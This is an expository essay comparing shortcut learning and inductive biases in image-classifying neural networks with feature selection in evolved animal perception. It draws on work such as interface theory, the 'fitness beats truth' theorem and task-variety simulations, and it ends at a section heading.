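# Inductive Biases and Feature Salience in Learned and Evolved Perception

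## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Animals and artificial neural networks both sort their inputs into categories, such as ripe and unripe, or cow and not cow. A scene nearly always has several properties that could be used to do this, and past experience rarely determines which of them a system will come to use. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one solution over others that fit its experience equally well. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and animal behaviour study these biases in perception. Many of them start from the view that animals, including people, attend to properties of the thing itself, such as its form or the way a living creature moves, while networks rely on textures, backgrounds and other cues that happen to accompany it. Researchers have not settled how far this contrast holds, or what produces it where it does.

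Cows are the standard example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels returned by Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. Clarifai labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". It labelled a third cow, also by the water, "mammal" but not "cow". The natural guess is that the service recognised cows partly by their pasture. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports many more errors on wildlife camera images from sites absent from the training pictures.

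A feature is any property of the input that could help with the answer, such as the cow's outline, the pattern of its hide, or the green underneath it. The outline is a core feature, meaning that it is tied to the category itself and so stays informative when circumstances change. The green is a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in the training conditions but fails under distribution shift. Distribution shift is a change between the conditions that shaped a system and those in which it is used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary test scores cannot expose a rule that uses a shortcut, because the rule passes every test on pictures from the same source as the training pictures.

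A learner may rely on the green of a pasture partly because of its predictivity, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the learner's experience. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines predictivity as $\Pr(y = \text{sign}(z))$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $z$ is the feature's value. Networks sometimes favour the less predictive of two features, however, so the paper adds a second term, availability, which is how easily a learner can extract and use a feature, apart from how predictive it is. The green is more available than an outline because a pasture fills most of a photograph and a crude tally of colours will find it, while finding an outline takes far more calculation.

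Salience is how strongly a feature draws a perceiver's attention or learning. A flickering light, for example, is salient to many animals whether or not it means anything. Reliance is how much a perceiver's decisions depend on a feature, and experimenters measure it by changing or removing the feature and observing how the decisions change. When a shortcut carries information of its own, even the best possible classifier for the same data would rely on it to some degree, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that level as "shortcut bias".

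### What "causally important" means

An object's own parts are mostly effects of its presence in a scene, and its surroundings can be among the causes. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) considered what would vanish from a scene if something else were removed. Without the car, its wheels would be gone too, so the car causes the wheels to be there. Without the asphalt, there would probably be no car. By the same reasoning, the pasture helps cause the cow to be there, so the common description of core features as the causally important ones is backwards for cows if taken literally.

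So "causally important" here has to mean that the feature still predicts the outcome when other things change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In their thought experiment, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries, but the difference in its strength shows that it is spurious.

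Their small worked example shows how a learner that only minimises error goes wrong. A quantity $X_1$ produces $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn produces $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. From $X_1$ alone the best prediction of $Y$ is simply $X_1$, whatever the noise. From both together it is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2 .$$

The learner puts a weight of about 0.91 on $X_2$ when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. If the way $X_2$ arises then changes, this prediction can be wrong by any amount, while the prediction from $X_1$ still holds.

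The stable predictor here is a cause of the label, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) lists two other kinds of stable feature: effects of the label, and "spouses", which are other causes of those effects. A feature is stable only relative to some range of changes. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method of Arjovsky and colleagues picks a predictor that is invariant but does worse in new environments. Someone also has to decide which changes matter, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

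Whether texture is a shortcut and shape a core feature therefore depends on the task. Texture is misleading for a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. But ripe and unripe fruit can have the same shape, and the outline of a field reveals little about the crop in it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than models for everyday photographs do, and that models for medical images emphasise colour. These findings are evidence about which features models use, but they don't establish which features are stable. Still, when surface features largely define a category, it would be odd to call relying on them a shortcut.

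### How a network comes by its features

A deep neural network consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units that feed it by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes on a transformed total, called its activation. Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs images through the network and compares the outputs with the correct labels. It then changes all the weights at once by small amounts, in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats the process with the next images. This procedure is called gradient descent. It adjusts weights in the same way whether they help detect the outline or the grass. The units resemble real neurons only loosely, and Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, advise taking the word "neural" with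 "more than a grain of salt".

Three families of network recur in this literature. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so its early layers respond to local patterns wherever they occur. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw information from any other; an additional "classification token" collects the information used for the final answer. Many networks of both families learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set holds 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Vision-language models learn from both images and text. Some match pictures to captions and others answer questions about a picture, but the training data for both kinds includes much that people chose to write about what they saw.

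### Represented, preferred, needed

The claim that a network "knows cows by their pasture" could mean that it contains information about the pasture, that it relies on the pasture over the animal when the two cues conflict, or that it needs the pasture to identify cows correctly. One of these can be true while another is false, and much of the argument in the field comes from confusing them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, count a feature as represented if a simple decoder can recover it from the activations in some layer. By that standard, networks represent a lot that their task doesn't require. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour alone, the irrelevant features became harder to decode than before training but stayed above chance.

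Decoding also does not show what drives a model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, a decoder could read the count from the patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, yet copying the activations of those patches changed nothing. In the middle layers, the decoder did poorly on the same patches, but copying their activations flipped the answer between one and two. The study used only one network and a toy task, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, removing features that only the decoder used changed the decoder's output but not the model's behaviour.

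A network shows a preference between cues when they conflict. In the best-known test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, each image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the test has 1,280 images across 16 categories and defines shape bias as $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. The score excludes answers that match neither, so a network that fails on most of the images can still have a high shape bias. Burgert and colleagues add that a network may follow a cue in these images because it is more salient, even if it is not the cue the network depends on in ordinary pictures.

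Testing whether a network needs a feature means removing that feature and measuring how much accuracy falls. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that accuracy may fall because the network relied on the feature, or because the operation destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories than another operation would. The strength of a blur can't be compared directly with the strength of a warp, because the two have no common unit.

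An experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) separates all three claims. It used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that a network must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In one version, every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. On test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network tended to follow the background when it conflicted with the bird. When the background was replaced by plain grey, accuracy for the worse-classified kind of bird was 94%, against 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network therefore represented the bird about as well as it could have and did not need the background. It had been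 pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned some of what it knew about birds before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining on other composites, except where the shortcut was both perfectly predictive and very much simpler than the core feature. Changing a feature and removing it can give quite different measures of reliance, so a claim about reliance means little unless the reader knows which the experimenter did.

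The same problem arises with animals. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story from Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to learn a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell, because the rats had been telling the paints apart by odour. The story is an anecdote, but the rats' correct choices in the original maze could not have revealed which feature they were using.

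### Evolution or a lifetime?

A nervous system has a longer history than an artificial neural network because evolution shapes it before it starts to learn. Inherited variants that lead to more surviving offspring become more common, and over many generations this changes the genes that guide the growth of eyes and brains. These genes only partly determine what an animal will perceive, because the system they build also learns by changing its connections during life. Natural selection is an outer process with a learning process inside it, and researchers disagree about whether training a network more closely resembles natural selection or learning during life.

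Buckman's undated essay, *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares training to evolution, the outer process, rather than to human learning. Training uses vastly more data than any person encounters, takes in new information slowly, and can wipe out old skills while adding new ones. These features fit evolution better than they fit learning. Human learning then corresponds to a trained language model picking up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Evolution also resembles gradient descent mathematically, since under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness. Buckman also raises two objections to the comparison, that large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold and that a newly trained model can do far more than a baby.

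Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, discusses whether AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly, but the objection to comparing AI training with evolution also applies here. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. Death then erases them, except for what culture passes on, and selection takes a single step. Nobody trains AI systems this way. Gradient descent also acts directly on the weights that do the perceiving, much as learning acts on a brain's connections, whereas selection changes perception only through a genome with far fewer parameters than the brain it helps to build. If training is like a lifetime, the closest equivalent to evolution is engineers' trial and error with architectures and training recipes.

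A third position is that training has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. A reader's comment under Buckman's essay points out that a child learns cats and dogs from a handful of examples, but the child's ancestors saw a great many, whereas a convolutional network starts from random weights. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give this position some support in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, arguing that networks with extensive earlier training can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start from scratch. Earlier training is in this way somewhat like what the child inherits from its ancestors.

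Whether we compare a network's training to an animal's lifetime, to evolution, or to both combined determines what counts as a fair test. Suppose a network needs thousands of pictures to learn a category that a child learns from three. If training corresponds to a lifetime, this is a real difference in learning, and a fair test gives an untrained network the same experience as one young animal. Even then, the animal starts with an evolved nervous system. If training corresponds to evolution, a fair test gives three examples to a network that has already finished training, since the child also builds on its species' history. For questions about features, the combined comparison seems the safest. Selection and gradient descent are mathematically similar in how they make changes, but we can infer little from that about what they change or where they start.

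### What could produce a difference

A hen and a network trained on photographs differ in nearly every way that might matter, including their starting structure. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in certain corners, and it learned to use location instead of shape. A convolutional network's structure would have prevented it from taking that shortcut. Even random weights make some features easier to decode than others. In the untrained networks that Hermann and Lampinen examined, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture.

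The learning rule differs too. Gradient descent, natural selection and synaptic change may reach different solutions even from the same starting point and data, so the cleanest way to test the rule's effect is to change only the rule. The objective, which defines what counts as an error, can also differ. A network that only has to separate cows from camels can rely on any feature that separates them, but an animal has to feed, flee and find its way, so a feature that helps with only one distinction is of little use to it.

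Experience is another cause. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, whereas an animal that lives among cows sees the same cow on grass, on a road and from behind. The order of the pictures may also matter. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the usual shuffling together of data from many sources destroys the information about which correlations vary between sources. Experience is also the hardest of these causes to separate from the others, because what a network learned in one round of training is part of its starting structure in the next.

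## What evolutionary theory predicts perception will pick out

Many vision scientists expect natural selection to favour accurate perception, because an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit is less likely to survive and reproduce. If they are right, animals have a simple reason to attend to an object's form rather than its usual surroundings. On a rival view, selection favours perception that tracks whatever predicts survival, whether or not it is accurate.

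The dispute is about veridical perception, which is perception whose distinctions preserve the structure of the world. Such perception can be very coarse. For example, an animal that can only tell "less" from "more" perceives a quantity veridically as long as everything it registers as "more" really is greater than everything it registers as "less". Researchers call what the animal registers on a given occasion a percept.

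### Perception as an interface

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, the psychologist Manish Singh and the mathematician Chetan Prakash defend the rival view, which they call the interface theory of perception. They compare perception to a computer's desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different places on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates interface theory with an imaginary frog whose eggs die in water that is too fresh or too salty. If the frog has four percepts for saltiness, it could use them for four successive bands of the scale, or for how well eggs do, so that a pool somewhat too fresh looks the same as a pool somewhat too salty. Interface theory predicts the second arrangement, because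 the difference between those two pools doesn't affect the eggs, so selection can't favour frogs that notice it. By the same reasoning, an evolved perceiver would use a shortcut feature wherever it predicted the payoff well enough, as dragonflies do when they lay eggs on polished surfaces that reflect light like water.

The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, a reply to critics, also makes the much stronger claim that space, time, objects, shape and movement are the wrong terms altogether for describing reality. One commentator, Hummel, objected that if this were true we could never know it. The frog example does little to support the stronger claim, since it assumes a world with pools and salt in it. The weaker claim, that perception groups things by their usefulness to the perceiver, is the one that bears on which features animals use.

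Even the weaker claim has an exception. The theory's proponents concede that if the payoff rises steadily with the true quantity, then sorting by payoff is the same as sorting by quantity, and the interface is veridical. They consider such cases rare, since too little water kills an animal by thirst and too much drowns it, and salt and oxygen work similarly. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, add that steadily rising functions are a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare in nature, because most possible functions jump about at random, and as Berke and colleagues point out, an animal would gain nothing from perceiving a quantity whose payoffs were random.

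### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash and colleagues consider a game in which two organisms take turns choosing among territories that hold different quantities of a resource. Neither organism can see these quantities. Each territory produces one of a limited number of sensory states, and both organisms know the probability of each quantity given that state and what each quantity is worth.

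The players use this knowledge differently. The "Truth" player works out the single most probable quantity for each sensory state, then chooses the state whose most probable quantity has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" player averages the payoff over all the quantities that could have produced each state, weighting each quantity by its probability.

Their numerical example replaces territories with three foods and two sensory states.

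| Food | How common | Chance of state 1 | Chance of state 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

After state 1, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so the expected payoff is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5. After state 2, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, so the expected payoff is (60 + 12 + 27)/15 = 6.6. An organism using the Truth strategy perceives only the most probable food, which is the second after state 1 and the third after state 2. It therefore chooses state 1, ignoring the small chance of a very valuable food, and earns 5 on average. An organism using the Fitness-only strategy chooses state 2 and earns 6.6 on average.

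The theorem generalises this. Over all possible payoff functions and all possible frequencies of world states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a large population, is at least

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of sensory states. This comes to a third for four states and 0.8 for eleven, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Fitness-only can never have the lower expected payoff on its first choice, because it picks the highest expected payoff by definition. Strict dominance can fail only when both players favour the same territory, and the proof puts the probability of that at $2/(n-1)$. To get this figure it treats the two favourites as if they were unrelated, which they would hardly be in a real habitat.

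A larger difficulty is that both players have the same sensory states and use Bayes' rule to work out what those states reveal about the world. Fitness-only keeps more of this information than Truth does. So the theorem compares two ways of making a decision, and the losing strategy, Truth, discards its uncertainty. The result is not evidence that percepts grouping things by payoff beat percepts preserving order. The published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), presents the result as conditional on the assumption that perception involves inference to states of the objective world. The paper rejects that assumption, but a reader who accepts it can also accept the theorem and conclude only that a good perceiver should weigh payoffs by their probabilities.

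Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from. An animal with eyes and limbs uses its sense of the space around it to choose nearly every movement, and Worden argues that no shortcut could replace an accurate model across so many choices. Some of the paper's evidence is informal, such as the observation that tiny insects land deftly on irregular surfaces. But the game does leave out this range of choices, since an organism in it only ever does one thing.

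### One percept for two tasks

Interface theory's early simulations compared the percepts themselves, but with a single payoff function. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a critique written for the Psychonomic Society, describes a hypothetical animal whose needs change. One day it needs a middling amount of a resource, and its percept perfectly signals "right amount". The next day it needs 75 units, but it can't tell 75 from 25, which is now far too little. An animal whose percept rises with the quantity can adapt by choosing a different percept.

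The model that Berke and colleagues adopted from interface theory has eleven resources, numbered 1 to 11, and the animal sees each as one of two colours. Knowing the current task, the animal works out which colour has the higher mean payoff and picks a resource of that colour. Suppose the first task pays 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 for resources 1 to 11. On this task alone, an interface percept that gives resources 4 to 8 one colour and the rest the other earns an average of (15 + 19 + 20 + 19 + 15)/5 = 17.6. A percept that preserves order, with the boundary between 5 and 6, earns an average of only 11, the mean for resources 6 to 11.

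A second task has a payoff of 20 for resources 2 to 5 and nothing for the rest. The interface groups 4 and 5 with three resources that are worthless in this task, so its better colour yields 8, while the order-preserving percept yields 16.

| Resources sharing a colour | First task | Second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8, against the rest | 17.6 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 to 5, against 6 to 11 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
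| 2 to 5, against the rest | 11.5 | 20 | 31.5 |

The order-preserving percept now beats the interface that suited the first task. But an interface that suits the second task does better than either, as the last row shows, because resources 2 to 5 also do tolerably well on the first task. Adding a second task can therefore remove one interface's advantage without making veridical perception the best option. Whether this happens depends on how the two sets of payoffs overlap.

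### Simulations with many tasks

Berke and colleagues simulated how percepts evolve under different numbers of tasks. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that coloured the eleven resources at random. In every generation, the agents made 100 choices, each among 2 to 11 resources, and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Each of an offspring's eleven colour assignments had a one in a thousand chance of switching. The simulation drew the task for each choice from a fixed pool of 1 to 2,000 tasks. They excluded payoffs that only rise or only fall, since these would have trivially made the interface veridical. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each pool size.

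They counted a colouring as veridical if it had a single boundary. With one task, a veridical colouring was the most common one at the end of 8% of the simulations, and many of these were accidental, because the payoffs happened to be highest near one end of the scale. The share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of all surviving agents had divided the scale as evenly as eleven resources allow.

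The variety of the tasks evidently matters more than their number. Many of the two thousand randomly drawn tasks closely resembled one another. In a second set of simulations, the researchers limited the pool to two tasks and varied how much their payoff functions overlapped. When the two functions were nearly identical, an interface won 90% of the time. When about half their area overlapped, veridical colourings won in 91% of simulations, and when only a tenth overlapped, they won in all of them.

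In the simulations, an agent could change which colour it chose from task to task but not how it saw the resources. The results depend on this assumption, which many psychologists dispute. If an animal could change how it saw the world for each goal, it could keep a separate interface for every task. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. They acknowledge that the wider question of whether goals alter perception is still controversial, and they make their argument conditional on the answer.

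The simulations are also limited to a single perceptual dimension, and "veridical" in them means only telling small from large. Berke and colleagues argue, without simulating it, that their result carries over to richer perception as long as the tasks far outnumber the dimensions an animal can perceive. With more dimensions than tasks, each dimension could specialise in one task and become an interface. They allow that interface theory may suit an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle. But a mammal's visual system has many channels, so it isn't obvious whether its tasks far outnumber its dimensions.

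### Which distinctions selection preserves

*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, March 2026) proves the pattern seen in the simulations, and the proof changes what the pattern means. Its model has a finite set of world states, a fixed encoding that assigns each state to a percept, and a set of tasks, each of which gives every state a value. For each task, the animal makes the best estimate of the value that its percept allows. The "risk" of an encoding is the average squared error of these estimates over all states and tasks, with more weight on tasks that the animal meets more often or has more at stake in.

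Everything then depends on how differently the tasks treat any two states $w_1$ and $w_2$. Dalla Riva measures this by the expected squared difference in their values,

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big],$$

where the average runs over the tasks $f$. If this is zero, no task that matters distinguishes the two states, and giving them the same percept costs nothing. If it is positive, merging them always adds to the risk. An encoding therefore has zero risk exactly when it merges only states that the animal's tasks treat alike. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding "ecologically veridical".

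In the first task, ten of the eleven resources form pairs with equal payoffs: 5 and 7, 4 and 8, 3 and 9, 2 and 10, and 1 and 11. Six percepts are therefore enough to perform this task without error. The second task gives different payoffs to the resources in every pair except 1 and 11. An animal with both tasks needs ten percepts, and it can still see 1 and 11 as the same, though they lie at opposite ends of the scale. Adding a task can raise the number of distinctions an animal needs but can never lower it.

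The theorem is thus about distinguishing states and does not require percepts to preserve their order. Dalla Riva would count an encoding as fully veridical if it gave every resource its own percept, even in scrambled order. The simulations of Berke and colleagues seemed to recover structure partly because they had only two colours and payoffs that changed smoothly along the scale. With so few percepts, some states must share one, and merging neighbours loses the least payoff.

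When an animal has fewer percepts than it needs, the theorem becomes a problem of choosing the mergers that do the least harm. Frequent or consequential tasks then get the finest distinctions. Dalla Riva gives the example of a bird of prey, whose eyes should distinguish small differences in movement even if they miss differences in texture among still objects. This apparent distortion of the world is the best use of the bird's limited capacity.

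Evolution need not arrive at the best possible encoding. Dalla Riva shows that selection lowers the average risk in each generation by an amount proportional to how much the population's encodings vary in risk, while mutation can raise it again. In a very large population, the process settles around the best encoding that mutation can reach. Distinctions that make little difference may also be lost, because mutation erodes them faster than selection restores them. In simulations with eleven states and eleven percepts, about 63% of the final population had fully veridical encodings when the tasks separated every pair of states well. The figure was about 17% when one pair was harder to separate, and near zero in the four other families of tasks. The average risk was low in all six families, so good performance is poor evidence that an animal perceives every difference.

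### When less information pays

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether knowing less about the world can be an advantage in itself, as interface theory is sometimes taken to mean. The paper lists every possibility in a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and three tasks, which are to report the first digit, to report the second, and to say whether the two differ. The four states can be grouped into percepts in fifteen ways.

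For the first-digit task, a percept that separates {00, 01} from {10, 11} carries one bit of information and allows a perfect score. Another percept distinguishes 01 and 11 individually but merges 00 with 10. It carries 1.5 bits on average but allows only 75% accuracy, because the merged states require different answers. The two percepts preserve different distinctions, and the first does better despite carrying less information because it happens to preserve the distinction the task needs.

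However, when one percept makes every distinction another makes and adds more, the animal can ignore the additions and do just as well. Among the 135 comparisons of this kind on the three tasks, the finer percept allowed a higher score in 90 and an equal score in 45. As the paper acknowledges, this illustrates a result that the statistician David Blackwell established in 1953. Merely removing distinctions can help only if each distinction carries a penalty. In that case a coarser percept can do better overall, and it always will when the two percepts allow equal scores, however small the penalty.

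This narrows what interface theory can claim. In the example with eleven resources, the interface beat the order-preserving percept on the first task because each had only two colours. With eleven colours and no penalty for using them, an animal with veridical perception would have done at least as well as one with any interface. Fitness-tuned percepts have their advantage where capacity is limited or carries a penalty. This is probably true of every real nervous system, but it makes the theory a claim about the efficient use of capacity, and the penalty varies between animals.

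In the same small world, an agent can perceive a distinction without using it. An agent that perceives all four states but keeps the response rule it used for one task gets only half the answers right on either of the others. Dalla Riva's theorem assumes that the animal always has the best response rule for the current task, and Berke and colleagues' agents also know which task they face.

### Changing conditions and causal models

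So far the tasks have varied while the frequencies of the world's states have stayed the same. Shortcuts also fail when the correlations between features change. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem about this case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

The agent observes some variables, makes a decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. It faces distribution shifts caused by outside interventions, which change how one or more variables arise and leave the other mechanisms alone. The agent has a policy for each shift, so it must in effect know what has changed or have adapted to it. Suppose its policy is optimal under every shift in a broad range, including mixtures of simpler shifts. Then, for almost all environments, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among the variables that affect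 the payoff, together with their probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its errors shrink as the agent's performance improves.

The proof blends two shifts in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent changes its decision. At that point the two decisions are equally good, which gives an equation that the probabilities in the environment must satisfy. Enough such equations determine the whole model.

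The example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ produces $Y$ and $Y$ produces $X_2$, shows why an agent would need causal knowledge. If something else begins to set $X_2$, the agent has to stop using $X_2$ and rely on $X_1$ to predict $Y$ well. If something else sets $X_1$ instead, both remain useful, because $X_1$ still produces $Y$ and $Y$ still produces $X_2$. An agent that responds correctly to both changes behaves as if it knew which variables cause which.

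The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies about animals. The agent's decision must not alter the other variables that determine its payoff, whereas an animal's actions often do. The best decision must also differ between conditions, since an agent that always made the same decision would reveal nothing. The theorem also requires a far wider range of shifts than any species encounters. It concludes that an observer could recover a causal model from what the agent does across all these shifts, but leaves open whether the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or perceives causes as such.

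### Does the optimiser matter?

None of the results about which percepts or policies are best depends on natural selection. The theorem of Prakash and colleagues compares payoffs using ordinary decision theory, and evolution enters only when the player with lower payoffs dies out. Richens and Everitt assume that an agent performs well but do not specify how it came to do so. Dalla Riva states that the results on optimal encodings would hold whether the encoding came from selection, gradient descent, or "divine fiat". Berke and colleagues used simulated evolution throughout and never trained the same agents in another way, but the advantage they found comes from the payoffs.

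Only Dalla Riva's proof that a population reaches a good encoding is specific to selection. Gradient descent would need a proof of its own, and Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, does not offer one. It does extend the account of what is optimal to language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. If the model's weights stay fixed after training, then one encoding serves every text, much as one visual system serves every goal. The lowest prediction error, or loss, that an encoding allows is

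$$L^* = H(Y\mid C,W) + I(Y;W\mid C,X),$$

where $Y$ is the next token, $C$ the text so far, $W$ the state of the world and $X$ the model's encoding of that state. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the state of the world. The second is the extra error that comes from merging states, and it vanishes only if the model merges none that predict different continuations in the training texts.

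The paper derives two ways such a model can fail. One is that pressure towards simplicity removes distinctions, starting with those that improve prediction least. The other is that a model that is perfect on its training texts can still make avoidable errors on new texts that depend on distinctions the old ones never required. Both have counterparts in evolution, where mutation erodes distinctions of little value and an animal may meet a situation its ancestors never did.

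The optimiser can still affect which encoding emerges when the theorems don't single one out. Several encodings may be equally good, so that an animal does just as well whether or not it sees resources 1 and 11 as the same. Others may be so nearly equal that the result depends on which one the optimiser reaches first or can maintain. The theorems about optimal solutions don't determine what gradient descent and natural selection will do in these cases, which include shortcuts that work perfectly in training.

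The two kinds of variety also have different effects. A variety of tasks forces a perceiver to represent more distinctions between states, but does not by itself determine which feature the perceiver relies on. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on birds represented the bird almost as well as it could have, yet still followed the background when the two conflicted. ImageNet's 1,000 categories require many distinctions, but adding more categories would not discourage a network from using pasture to recognise cows if the cows in the pictures still stood in pastures. That would require cows to appear without pastures, or pastures without cows, while the learner is still penalised for its mistakes. The theory therefore predicts that evolution, too, will leave a shortcut in place wherever a species' surroundings have kept it reliable. Selection experiments on flies can test this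 prediction.

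## What learning theory says about the features gradient descent favours

Networks trained by gradient descent sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features because it is more available. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations but disagree about how much of the bias comes from gradient descent itself.

### A model with two features

Hermann and colleagues made artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden quantities, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. These are normally distributed with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$ and variance 1, so each usually has the same sign as the label. A larger $\mu$ makes the signs agree more often, which raises the feature's predictivity. A $\mu$ of 1.036 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and a $\mu$ of 1.282 gives 0.90.

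The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the features' amplifications. Amplification stands for anything that makes a feature larger in the input, such as covering more of a picture or varying over a wider range. Availability also depends on nesting, which is how deeply a feature is buried. To nest a feature, the researchers pass it through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that a learner has to undo those layers to recover it.

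After training, they test the network on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, evenly spaced on a grid. The reliance score compares how closely the network's answers follow the sign of $z_s$ with how closely they follow the sign of $z_c$. It is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Shortcut bias is then

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}} ,$$

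where the second term is the score of the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.90. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks favoured whichever feature was more amplified. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias towards the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers.

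The bias also depended on what each unit does with its total. A linear unit passes the total on unchanged. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear unit, passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks of ReLUs, and networks whose units apply a smooth S-shaped curve called tanh, had a larger bias than networks of linear units with the same starting weights and data. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce a bias. As expected, networks were also biased towards a shallowly buried feature over a deeply buried one.

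The same pattern appeared in pictures. In one test, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a standard convolutional network relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it was less predictive than the square's. In Waterbirds, the composite pictures of birds on land or water, networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour. The pictures are still composites, but these changes affected how available the background was without affecting how well it predicted the label.

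### Why an amplified feature starts ahead

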